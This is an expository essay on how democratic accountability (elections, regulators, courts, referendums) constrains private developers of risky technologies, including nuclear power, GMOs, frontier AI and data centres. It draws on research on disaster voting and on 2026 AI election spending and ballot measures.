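# Whether democratic accountability restrains risky technology deployment by private developers

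## What would it take for a democracy to constrain a private developer?

Private companies build many of the technologies that can harm people who had no part in the decision to release them, including nuclear reactors, drugs, industrial chemicals, genetically modified organisms and, more recently, general-purpose artificial intelligence. Democracies have several ways to stop a release that the public would find unacceptable. Voters elect legislators, legislators write laws and set up regulators, and courts hear claims from people who have suffered harm or expect to. Scholars of technology and politics have long asked how well these arrangements work against private companies. The question is easy to answer wrongly because technologies stall for many reasons unrelated to democracy.

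Private developers here are companies, universities and other non-state organisations that build a technology and decide when to use or release it. Accountability would let the public restrain them, but people use the word very loosely. The public administration scholar Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, compared it to a "dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning, in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, his term for whoever receives the account. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences such as fines, criminal penalties, a veto or a ruined career.

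Scholars have disputed whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction, even if never imposed, distinguishes giving an account from merely providing information. By this standard, a company that posts a safety report on its website is transparent, but it is accountable only if a specific body can question the report and impose consequences for a bad answer.

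*Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova 2020) distinguishes three types of accountability by who holds the government to account. In vertical accountability, citizens do so through elections and political parties. In horizontal accountability, state institutions such as legislatures, courts and oversight agencies demand information from the executive and punish misconduct. Diagonal accountability comes from the press and civil society. Journalists can uncover and publicize information but cannot impose penalties, so this type ultimately depends on the other two.

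Lührmann and colleagues measured all three forms for 177 countries and territories from 1900 to 2016, using data from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project in which experts score how political institutions behave in practice. Vertical and horizontal scores correlate at 0.72, so they usually rise and fall together. Mismatches are more common among states with little accountability overall. Iran, for example, scores low overall but has comparatively strong oversight bodies. Researchers comparing democracies with autocracies therefore cannot assume that only democracies have working checks.

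The scheme describes governments and needs some adjustment to fit a company. The diagonal form carries over almost unchanged, since a newspaper can expose a firm as readily as it can a ministry. Legislatures, courts and regulators can also act against a firm, but they have authority over it, so this form is no longer horizontal. The vertical form is missing, because voters cannot remove a chief executive at the next election as they can a minister.

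### The chain from voter to firm

Voters therefore have to control a company through other people. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, a comparison of 17 West European countries, traces the delegation of power from voters to members of parliament, then to the prime minister and cabinet, then to individual ministers, and finally to civil servants. Bovens describes accountability as running back along the same chain, with each party answering to the one before it. The chain stops at civil servants, so it needs one more link to reach a firm, which is the legal power of a regulator or a court. For most purposes, the chain can be shortened to voter, legislator, regulator or court, and firm.

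The added link has a different basis from the others. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, the opening of a study of democratic governance, gives two grounds on which a political forum can demand an account from an actor: the forum delegated power to the actor, or the actor's decisions affect the forum. Nobody delegated power to a chemical company, so the public can demand an account only on the ground that the company's decisions affect it. Such claims are open to dispute because people who say a decision harmed them must show that it caused the harm.

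A hypothetical example shows how easily the chain of democratic accountability can break. A firm wants to sell a spray-on insulating foam for houses, even though its own tests suggest that the foam gives off a gas that scars the lungs after about ten years.

Most people tell pollsters they dislike the insulation foam, but they vote on taxes and schools. The issue has low salience, meaning that it has little effect on how they vote, so a legislator can ignore it without losing votes. Even if enough voters care and the legislature passes a law on indoor air, the law may cover paint and carpets but leave out insulation, or it may create an agency with four inspectors for the whole country. Under a better law, the agency may still rely on whichever test results the firm chooses to submit, or its director may decide that a fight with a large employer is not worth having. A homeowner could sue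 instead, but if her lungs are still healthy, the judge may find that she lacks standing, which requires a concrete injury of her own. And if the agency fines the firm two million dollars, a firm that earns two hundred million from the foam can pay and keep selling it.

Constraint on a developer, then, needs four conditions to hold together:

1. Someone outside the firm learns of the risk in time.
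2. That person or body has the authority to act.
3. It is willing to act.
4. It can impose a consequence that the firm cannot absorb.

A single forum rarely meets all the conditions. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* notes that voters can punish directly but may know little, while the media may know a great deal but have no formal power to punish, so one forum often needs another. Willingness is the easiest condition to miss when reading statutes. Schillemans and Busuioc (2015), in *Predicting public sector accountability*, argue from empirical findings that the problem is often forums that fail to do their part, whereas the usual theory of accountability focuses on agents who drift from their instructions. Parliaments with large formal powers can be "paper tigers" in the same way. The fourth condition depends on the firm as much as on the forum, since a company that owns less than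 the damage it could cause is judgment-proof, meaning that it is not deterred by the part it cannot pay.

### Why an unused sanction can still work

A firm may hold back because it expects a sanction, without anyone having to impose one. Let *G* be what the firm stands to gain by selling the foam, *S* the penalty if the authorities act, and *p* the firm's estimate of the chance that they will. A firm that cares only about money, and does not mind risk, holds back when

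*p* × *S* > *G*.

The first three conditions determine *p*. Suppose the firm estimates a 50% chance that the agency learns of the gas, an 80% chance that the agency then turns out to have authority, and a 50% chance that it then chooses to act. The chance of a penalty, *p*, is the product of these, 0.2. With a penalty of $100 million, the expected loss is $20 million, so the firm sells the foam if it would earn $30 million. An inspector in the plant would make discovery certain, raising *p* to 0.4 and the expected loss to $40 million. The firm would then keep the foam off the market, even though the penalty is no larger and nobody has paid one. But if the firm's assets total only $50 million, it can lose no more than that, so the expected loss falls back to $20 million and the firm sells the foam.

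Political scientists call this effect the law of anticipated reactions, a phrase from Friedrich in 1937. They have mostly applied it to politicians who expect the judgement of voters, but there is some evidence for it among firms. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied environmental self-regulation in two European industries and found that the threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves. After heading off the legislation, the companies carried out their promises under only weak government pressure. In Meyer's study of the European intermodal transport industry (freight that moves between road, rail and ship), the industry found the European Commission's threat of legislation very credible, but the threat did not have the effect that the theory predicts. A credible threat can therefore influence firms, but not reliably,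 and its effect may weaken once legislation is no longer likely.

### Restraint and constraint

Accountability is hard to observe because developers may change their behavior in anticipation of it. If a regulator fines nobody for a year, that could mean every firm fears the regulator or that none does. Similarly, a technology may never reach the market because its developer expected to be held accountable, or for unrelated reasons. It therefore helps to distinguish restraint from constraint. Restraint means that a developer or a government refused, delayed, limited or withdrew a technology, whatever the cause. Constraint is restraint that happened because an accountability mechanism acted, or because the developer expected it to act.

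A democratic mechanism constrains a developer if the developer would have acted differently without it. Suppose the foam company withdraws its product a week after a hostile hearing in the legislature. If builders had already stopped buying the foam because a rival product was cheaper, the hearing may have had no effect on the decision, despite the timing. Constraint can also be a matter of degree. If a firm would have waited nine months for its own reasons but waits twelve because a regulator insists, the regulator has constrained it for three months.

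Scholars of international law have argued over the same problem for decades. States mostly comply with the treaties they sign, but Downs, Rocke and Barsoom objected that this does not show that treaties work, because high compliance often reflects treaties that require little more than states would have done anyway. Von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) describes this as a selection problem. A state may comply because it made the commitment, or because of the same conditions that led it to sign. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replies that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them, so evidence of selection does not rule out a real effect.

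A safety law that codifies what the leading firms already do will have excellent compliance but will constrain those firms little, though it may still constrain firms that lag behind or stop a leader from backsliding later. Compliance figures alone therefore can't show whether a law has changed what firms do. Better evidence comes from what a firm planned before the law was introduced, what similar firms did where there was no such law, and what happened when the law weakened.

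### Control before and after harm

A democracy can control a private developer before deployment, through permission, testing or prohibition, or after harm has occurred, through damages, fines or electoral defeat. Bovens treats accountability as mainly retrospective and control as the wider category, since a government can direct conduct by orders or incentives without asking anyone to explain anything. A flat ban on the foam would be control of this kind, and the public would influence it through legislators' need to face voters. A licensing hearing is closer to accountability proper, because the firm has to justify its plans to an agency that can question and reject them.

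Controlling a technology before it causes harm seems clearly better where the harm might be large or permanent, but it faces a standard objection, now called the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar of technology David Collingridge set out in 1980. Society can control a technology in its early stages but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of risk management, attributes the difficulty of late control to resistance from people who have invested in the technology and adjusted their lives to it. The article also describes a related problem from work on fisheries and other natural resources, where political pressure favours the optimistic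 reading of uncertain facts and leads to overexploitation.

Three of the four conditions conflict in this dilemma, because waiting gives an agency knowledge but weakens its authority and willingness to act. An agency that must license the foam before anybody has lived with it lacks evidence. Ten years later it would have the evidence, but restricting the foam would then affect an established industry, its workforce and a million insulated houses.

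To make technology easier to control, Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that society can later correct, which is one reason to favour many small installations over a few very large ones. *Social Control of Technological Risks* goes further and argues that experience since the 1970s refutes the strongest form of his dilemma. Novel technologies often do harm in familiar ways. Regulators could know what exhaust does without understanding every new engine, and they did catch up, though only after letting millions of dirty cars onto the road. In other cases, such as civil aviation, engineers and operators built precaution into equipment and routines. The paper acknowledges that catching up counts as success only where the damage is gradual and reversible. The hard cases include risks with newly discovered causes and "diffuse, expansive, and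 weakly defined technological capabilities", a description that seems to fit general-purpose AI rather well.

### Frontier AI developers and internal deployment

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, defines the term in law (the AGORA database of AI laws includes the text as *California SB 53*, 2025). Under the act, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and a frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. The act places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which does not include the developer's own use.

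Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release, has become important. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain how it differs from a public launch. Companies often run internal versions that lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests. They may also let a model write experimental code, start training runs or direct other AI systems, which a customer's chatbot could not do on the company's servers. Developers use these systems to speed up AI research, so choices that nobody outside the company can see help determine what the public gets later, and how soon.

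When a developer uses a system only internally, a democracy struggles to meet the first of the four conditions, that someone outside learns of the risk in time. Internal use produces none of the user complaints, independent testing, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors that a public release does. It also removes the release date, the natural moment to impose controls in advance, because a company can keep modifying an internal system without ever launching it. In April 2025, the primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* described governance of internal deployment as apparently absent. California has since required large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) still found outside oversight limited. Kwon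 and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, which have federal inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data, and with drug companies, which must give the Food and Drug Administration their trial protocols before testing starts.

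## Do voters punish governments that let risky technology through?

Voters can remove the politicians who decide how closely the state supervises a company, though not the company's managers. When people vote to keep or remove a government based on what happened while it held office, political scientists call it retrospective voting. Most of the research concerns the economy, where incumbents tend to win after good years and lose after bad ones.

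To hold a government accountable for allowing or blocking a risky product, voters would have to see the result, attribute it to the government rather than to the company, bad luck or whoever held office before, and give it enough weight to change their vote. A politician who foresees this has a reason to act before any harm occurs, even if he cares only about keeping his seat.

Rare disasters generally make it harder for voters to hold governments to account. Suppose an agency blocks an insulating foam that would scar people's lungs. Nobody falls ill, and nobody can identify the people who would have. Voters see only a missing product and perhaps a closed factory. If the agency allows the foam, the illness takes ten years to appear, and by then the responsible ministers may have retired. Even a voter who knows all this has only one vote to cover foam, taxes, schools and every other issue.

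### What American voters rewarded after disasters

The best-known test of these worries is *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which compared two kinds of US federal spending on disasters such as floods, storms and earthquakes. Relief spending pays for losses and repairs after a disaster, while preparedness spending pays for measures such as flood control and firefighter training beforehand. Presidents don't cause natural disasters, so it is easier to separate voters' reaction to the government's conduct from their reaction to the event.

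Healy and Malhotra assembled county data on votes, disaster damage and federal spending for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They used a regression to compare each county with itself over time, controlling for nationwide changes in each election year. The estimates therefore depend on whether the president's party did better in a county when it received more than its usual share of federal spending.

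Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 a head was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The coefficient for preparedness spending was slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero (−0.136, standard error 0.104). Relief helped the president's party only when it went directly to individuals, for instance as compensation for lost crops. Money for shared needs such as clearing debris had no detectable effect.

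Healy and Malhotra also report, briefly, that disaster damage itself had no statistically significant effect on the vote. The estimate was negative, and it roughly doubled when they looked only at the year before the election, so voters may punish incumbents somewhat, even though the study could not detect it. Achen and Bartels had earlier found that voters do punish incumbents for droughts and floods. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the federal government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast, yet the president's party lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suspect that voters remembered the early coverage of the mishandled rescue.

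Federal spending shifted toward relief, as one would expect from these incentives. In the three years before the 1988 election, the government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election it spent about 5 cents, or 1 cent excluding a firefighting programme that mostly concerned terrorism.

### Checking the return on a dollar of preparedness

Voters' indifference to preparedness does harm only if preparedness works. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness spending prevents about $15 of future damage. In their regression, a 1% rise in this spending over two election cycles cut damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, so the 1% rise saved about $49.4 million. The rise cost $6.7 million, so each dollar saved $7.37 in that cycle alone.

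The project goes on preventing damage in later cycles, but Healy and Malhotra discount those benefits by 4% a year for interest and 6% a year for wear. Over four years the two factors come to 1.17 and 1.26. Adding up all future cycles gives

$7.37 ÷ (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15.5.

Healy and Malhotra round slightly differently and get $15.35. The arithmetic is right, but the estimate is much rougher than it looks, because the standard error on the 0.105 implies a 95% range of about $3 to $27. The calculation also applies the percentage saving to damage in every county, although only 35% of the observations had any preparedness spending, and a 1% increase has no effect where spending is zero. If counties without such spending suffered much of the damage, the true return is lower. Healy and Malhotra also caution that the figure is an average and that the next dollar would probably achieve less,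 because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first. Preparedness still looks worth the money, but the fifteen-to-one figure is too uncertain to rely on.

### Do voters dislike prevention, or do they not see it?

The main critics dispute what the county results reveal about voters, not the results themselves. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a formal model in which voters are fully rational but only politicians know their own motives. Voters in the model are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, but they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish an incumbent who spent more.

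Mistrust can make this behaviour sensible. If corrupt politicians like big projects because they can steer the contracts to friends, a voter who sees heavy spending has some reason to doubt the politician behind it. And if incumbents expect that reaction, few will spend heavily, so election returns will contain few cases of it. The model shows that underspending doesn't require foolish voters, but not that mistrust is the actual cause.

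Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, think voters want disaster prevention and would reward it. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. They also described a hypothetical governor seeking re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Extra spending on prevention gained the governor 3.3 times as much support as extra spending on relief.

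Surveys like this are limited because approving of an imaginary governor requires no sacrifice, and the respondents were not a random sample. Gilens and colleagues therefore looked at real votes too. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved nine of the eleven disaster-preparedness referendums (82%) that state legislatures put on general-election ballots, compared with 75% of such referendums on all subjects.

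These findings are compatible with the county results. Survey respondents were told what the governor had done, and a referendum names the project on the ballot, but in an ordinary election most voters probably never hear about the levee. Healy and Malhotra found that voters ignored large projects as much as small ones, but they could not rule out this explanation because they had no measure of press coverage. Politicians may make the problem worse, because they have little reason to advertise prevention if they think voters care more about relief. Gilens and colleagues cite a study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor in which state legislators wrongly believed this about their constituents. Short, quoted in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), thinks a backlash against prevention spending is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, both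 parties support it and officials explain why it is needed. Few disputes over new technology will meet all three conditions.

Voters' attention also fades. Healy and Malhotra report that in late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions differed a little, but hardly enough to explain such a large drop.

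The most careful measurement of how long voters remember comes from Germany. The Elbe flooded in August 2002, about a month before a federal election, and Chancellor Schröder's government sent 45,000 soldiers and created a relief fund of €7.1 billion. Bechtel and Hainmueller, in *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (2011), compared changes in the vote in flooded and unflooded districts. They estimate that the response raised the Social Democrats' share in flooded districts by 7 percentage points. About a quarter of that gain remained in the 2005 election, and none in 2009. They regard this effect as an upper limit, because the aid was enormous, arrived just before the vote and plainly came from the government. A minister who blocks a product to prevent illness ten years from now can expect a much smaller reward from voters.

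### From floods to technology

Malhotra later extended the argument to pandemics in an article for Good Authority, though he and Healy had earlier noted its limits. The United States spent heavily on airport security after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Healy and Malhotra point out that airport security is more visible to passengers than a levee upstream.

Technology policy differs from disaster spending in ways that could make prevention either more or less attractive to politicians. Few people oppose a levee, but a company that stands to lose a product will fight, so a politician who prevents harm from technology may face opposition that the presidents in Healy and Malhotra's study did not. But a safety rule usually costs taxpayers little, so waste is less of a worry. A technological accident also has a culprit, so voters may turn on the politicians who trusted the company, or the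 politicians may escape by blaming it. Floods recur often enough to show what prevention is worth, while a new technology has no such record. The disaster studies therefore give good reason to doubt that voters will reward quiet, successful prevention, but they are much weaker evidence about how voters would react to a visible accident that the government could have stopped.

### Quiet politics

Companies also have more power over issues that get little attention. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued this in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, a 2011 book about the rules for corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. Few voters follow takeover rules. Politicians depend on managers for expertise, lobbyists meet little organised opposition, and journalists have little reason to challenge the companies' account. Managers therefore tend to get the rules they want.

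When voters pay close attention to an issue, politicians compete for their support, and lobbyists' private access helps them less. Businesses can still win, but they have to make their case publicly. If Culpepper is right, AI companies' political spending should be most effective when the public is paying little attention to AI.

### The midterms of November 2026

Two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, spent heavily in the US midterms to influence AI policy. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It wanted a single national framework for AI, which in practice would mean federal law overriding state laws (preemption). Public First, which two former members of Congress founded to oppose it,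 wanted stricter rules and no preemption. According to the newsletter HR NEWS (2026), the AI company Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the money not go to elections.

NDTV Profit (2026) reported that Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won, with two races still uncalled. These win rates, 59% and 85%, are almost useless for measuring influence, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it.

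The June primary for a Democratic House seat in Manhattan drew the most attention of any contest. Alex Bores, a state legislator who wrote New York's AI safety law, was far from the lead when Leading the Future made him its first target. Weigel (2025) reported at the time, in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, that the attack raised his profile. Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39.1%, with 85% of the vote counted.

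Industry money may have contributed to Bores's defeat, but the evidence for this is weak. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, while Public First spent more to support him, about $13 million according to HR NEWS or $15 million according to NDTV Profit. Lasher also had endorsements from the governor and the retiring incumbent, and $10 million in spending from a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Bores might have done worse if the industry had ignored him. The episode also led Brockman to drop a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested.

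Both networks then pulled back. HR NEWS, summarising The Intercept's analysis of federal filings, reported in late October that they had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The Intercept attributes the retreat to AI's growing unpopularity, as Culpepper would predict. But unpopularity can't be the whole explanation, because Public First, which was on the popular side, had spent only $1.1 million on the general election by October 26, against Leading the Future's $7.4 million.

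Some of the candidates the industry supported offer better evidence. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida, and Donalds then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. They may have held these views all along, but they expressed them publicly despite the industry's support, on an issue that voters had begun to notice.

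### How AI could matter to most voters and decide few votes

Polls on AI appear to contradict each other. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites NBC exit polls in which 55% of voters in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. It also cites an October poll by the *New York Times* and Siena in which fewer than 1% of respondents named AI and data centres as the most important issue in that vote.

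The numbers are compatible because the pollsters asked different questions. A voter can call any number of issues "major" but can name only one as the most important. If 100 voters all cared most about prices and 55 of them also regarded AI as a major factor, an exit poll would show 55% for AI, while a poll asking for the top issue would show zero. AI and data centres also ranked low in a Gallup poll that Cato cites, at tenth out of eleven issues.

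Neither question measures how many people would switch sides over AI, which is what a legislator most needs to know. The October figure suggests that very few would switch for that reason alone, though even a few can be enough in a close race. The exit polls probably overstate the effect, since people readily agree that a serious-sounding issue matters when asked about it directly. Voters who called AI a major factor also leaned Democratic. AI may have moved them towards the Democrats, or they may already have been Democrats who picked up the concern from their own candidates.

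The questions also combined AI with data centres, the large computer facilities that AI companies need. Data centres have drawbacks that people can see now, including higher electricity bills, and voters in dozens of cities restricted them by ballot measure. These conditions favour retrospective voting. The possibility that a company will release a dangerous model lacks that immediacy, so a vote against a local data centre is poor evidence that voters would punish a government for allowing such a release.

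Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and many of them had campaigned against technology companies, but the national swing makes it hard to tell how much this helped them. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democratic victories in Texas and Ohio in which candidates made an issue of data centres. In South Carolina, a super PAC with close links to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Brad Carson of Public First took her defeat as proof that supporting data centres cannot help a candidate. But Republicans lost across the country, including in races where AI hardly came up, and voters cared most about the economy.

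To separate the effect of AI from the party swing, researchers would need a comparison like the one Bechtel and Hainmueller made on the Elbe, testing whether Democrats who campaigned on AI gained more than Democrats in similar districts who did not. Primaries remove the party swing because every candidate belongs to the same party, but their results were mixed. Public First supported Bores, who lost, and Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who narrowly won with more than $1.6 million in support from the group.

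Members of Congress may respond before researchers settle the question. In the syndicated report that NDTV Profit carried, Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser now at a progressive advocacy group, predicted that members would fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money. Even a majority that fears voters may not be enough to pass a law. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and the president, who favours light regulation, can veto any bill that passes.

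## What happens when citizens vote on a technology directly?

A referendum bypasses most of the steps between voters and firms. Citizens can vote on a technology separately from issues such as taxes and schools, and a reluctant legislature has less power to ignore the result. Whether the result binds a private company depends on who owns the technology and on the legal force of the vote. In the best-known cases, the public already owned most of the technology.

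| Vote | Result | Owner | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Zwentendorf reactor, 5 November 1978 | 50.5% against starting it | State and provincial utilities | The finished plant never ran |
| Sweden, nuclear power, 23 March 1980 | 58% for two slow phase-out options, 38.7% for closure within ten years | State, municipal and private owners | Twelve reactors ran; two closed by government order, in 1999 and 2005 |
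| Italy, nuclear power, 8–9 November 1987 | 72% to 81% against, on three questions | ENEL, a state company | The last working plants closed by 1990 |
| Sacramento, Rancho Seco reactor, 6 June 1989 | 53.4% for closure | A public utility with an elected board | The plant shut the next day |
| Switzerland, genetically modified crops, 27 November 2005 | 55.7% for a five-year moratorium | Private seed companies | Parliament repeatedly extended the moratorium |
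| Italy, new reactors, 12–13 June 2011 | 94% against | Planned by Enel, by then part-private, and France's EDF | The government dropped the programme |

Austrians voted against their state-owned power companies' nuclear reactor by fewer than 30,000 votes out of more than three million. Views on nuclear power may not have decided the result, because Chancellor Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave opposition supporters who liked the reactor a reason to vote no. He lost but stayed in office, and his party gained seats the following spring.

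Sacramento's voters had even more control, since they elected the utility's board and paid its bills. The Rancho Seco nuclear plant had broken down often and produced well under half the power it was built for, so the vote to close it resembled a decision by shareholders to close an underperforming factory.

Some Swedish reactors had private shareholders, but the referendum on nuclear power was only advisory, and every option on the ballot called for an eventual phase-out. Parliament set a 2010 deadline for the phase-out and later abandoned it. When the government closed the two reactors at Barsebäck, their part-private owner, Sydkraft, fought the order in court and received compensation.

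Both Italian votes on nuclear power followed accidents abroad, at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, and the government had already suspended its nuclear plans before the 2011 vote. Only the Swiss moratorium on genetically modified crops applied mainly to private firms. When it began, no firm had a modified crop approved for Swiss fields, so it did not halt any existing cultivation.

### How a failed initiative changed California law

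California's Proposition 15 of 1976 is a better test, because private utilities owned most of the state's nuclear projects. Campaigners put it on the 8 June ballot by petition. It would have allowed new reactors only if the federal cap on the industry's accident liability was lifted or waived and two-thirds of each house of the legislature agreed that the safety systems worked and the waste could be stored safely. Existing plants would have had to cut their output if these conditions were not met.

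Voters rejected it by about two to one. Similar initiatives lost in six other states that November.

A California Assembly committee had held long hearings on the initiative and drafted three milder bills, which Governor Jerry Brown signed five days before the vote. The most important barred the state energy commission from approving a new nuclear plant until the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Another set a condition about fuel reprocessing, and the third ordered a study of building reactors underground. The timing suggests that legislators wanted to give worried voters a reason to reject the stricter initiative.

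Two private utilities, Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern California Edison, sued, arguing that federal law on atomic energy preempted the state's rules. In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court agreed that only the federal government could regulate radiation safety, and that a moratorium based on safety fears would be invalid. But states had always decided whether they needed a power plant and what it should cost customers. California argued that a reactor with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down, leaving customers to pay for it. Although the law grew out of a safety campaign, the Court accepted the economic purpose legislators had given, declined to search for a hidden one, and so upheld the law.

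The law affected at least one private project. San Diego Gas & Electric dropped its planned Sundesert plant in 1978 after legislators refused to exempt it from the new rules. It is harder to judge how much else the law prevented, because utilities across the United States were cancelling reactors in those years as costs rose and demand slowed.

### The Cambridge review board

Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had an unusually direct part in the city's decision on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, though the city held no referendum. In 1976 Harvard was planning a laboratory for experiments at P3, the second-highest of four containment levels. Some of its biologists objected, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci called public hearings. In July the city council imposed a three-month halt on P3 and P4 experiments at Harvard and MIT. It later extended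 the halt, while less risky work continued.

The city then appointed the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, a panel of residents who did not work in the field, including a physician, a structural engineer and a nun. They spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended allowing the research, with more safeguards than the National Institutes of Health required.

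The federal guidelines bound only researchers who took federal money. In February the council made them binding on everyone in the city and added local oversight, including checks on whether experimental organisms resisted antibiotics. Cambridge thereby constrained two private universities, though the halt lasted only about seven months. The rules did not keep Biogen and many other biotechnology companies from later settling there.

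Cambridge learned of the risk early because Harvard scientists disagreed in public. Without that dispute, neighbours would have taken the P3 laboratory for an ordinary renovation.

### Data centres on the ballot, November 2026

The largest recent set of direct votes was on data centres, the buildings that house AI systems. In November, voters passed 44 measures restricting data centres, 21 of them in Ohio, according to Rosebud Consulting, quoted in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* also reports 44 results against data centres, out of 47 measures, with two still undecided. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. According to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, voters there declined to require public hearings before large industrial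 projects are approved.

The measures varied. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) shows that eleven of Ohio's 21 were bans, most of them on facilities drawing more than 25 megawatts. The bans won between 61% and 82% of the vote in unofficial results. Wilmington voters reversed four rezonings. Two other communities rejected proposals favourable to data centres, so the count of 44 "passed" measures is slightly imprecise. Grove City will now hold a citywide vote on very large developments, and the village of Perry will require developers who want tax incentives to post a bond to back their promises of jobs and revenue. The strictest limits may be in Kansas, where The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) describes a ten-year ban on the facilities that use the most water. Only another public vote can reverse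 it.

Some voters also removed officials over their past decisions. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, recalled three city commissioners after the commission approved a data centre for Meta, and voters in Urbana recalled their mayor.

Citizens sometimes needed a court order to get a measure on the ballot. The council in Trenton, Ohio, did not certify a petition to ban data centers, even though election officials had verified 336 signatures, and the Ohio Supreme Court ordered a vote (Court News Ohio, *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*). The ban passed with 80% of the vote.

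### What the votes stopped

The clearest cancellation came in Oregon, a city near Toledo. Vantage Data Centers said after the vote that its project would not go ahead as proposed, according to a local television report cited in AIStockWire's *Eight Ohio Towns Voted to Ban Data Centers Above 25 Megawatts* (2026). Elsewhere the effect is doubtful or absent:

- Amazon said it was disappointed by the ban in Sunbury, where it planned a $2 billion site, but Hafeez, in *Ohio voters pass charter amendments to ban hyper-scale data centers*, reports no cancellation.
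- Amazon's 18-building site at Trenton lies outside the city limits, so the city's ban does not reach it.
- Piqua had signed its agreements for the Meta project before the vote, and the city does not know whether the ban applies.
- Granville had no project to stop, and organisers there called their ban largely symbolic.

A small city may have the authority to refuse a developer but be unable to afford the resulting lawsuit. Thor Equities sued Urbana in June over earlier zoning changes and a moratorium, then offered $50 million to settle if it could build. If the city continues to fight the suit, it could owe more than $100 million in damages, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026).

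National figures suggest that local opposition was already stopping projects before November. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) cites a count by the firm Relae of 16 data centres stopped in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments denied seven, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew five. Relae put the lost investment at $64 billion. Heatmap Pro's estimate for the same quarter, reported in *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (Random Lengths News, 2026), is about twice as large.

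Both figures probably overstate the restraint, because companies announce far more data centres than they build. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) avoids this problem by using satellite images to track when foundations and steel appear. Developers began building 8.4 gigawatts of capacity in the third quarter, 28% less than in the previous quarter, which was a record, but October was the second-busiest month on record.

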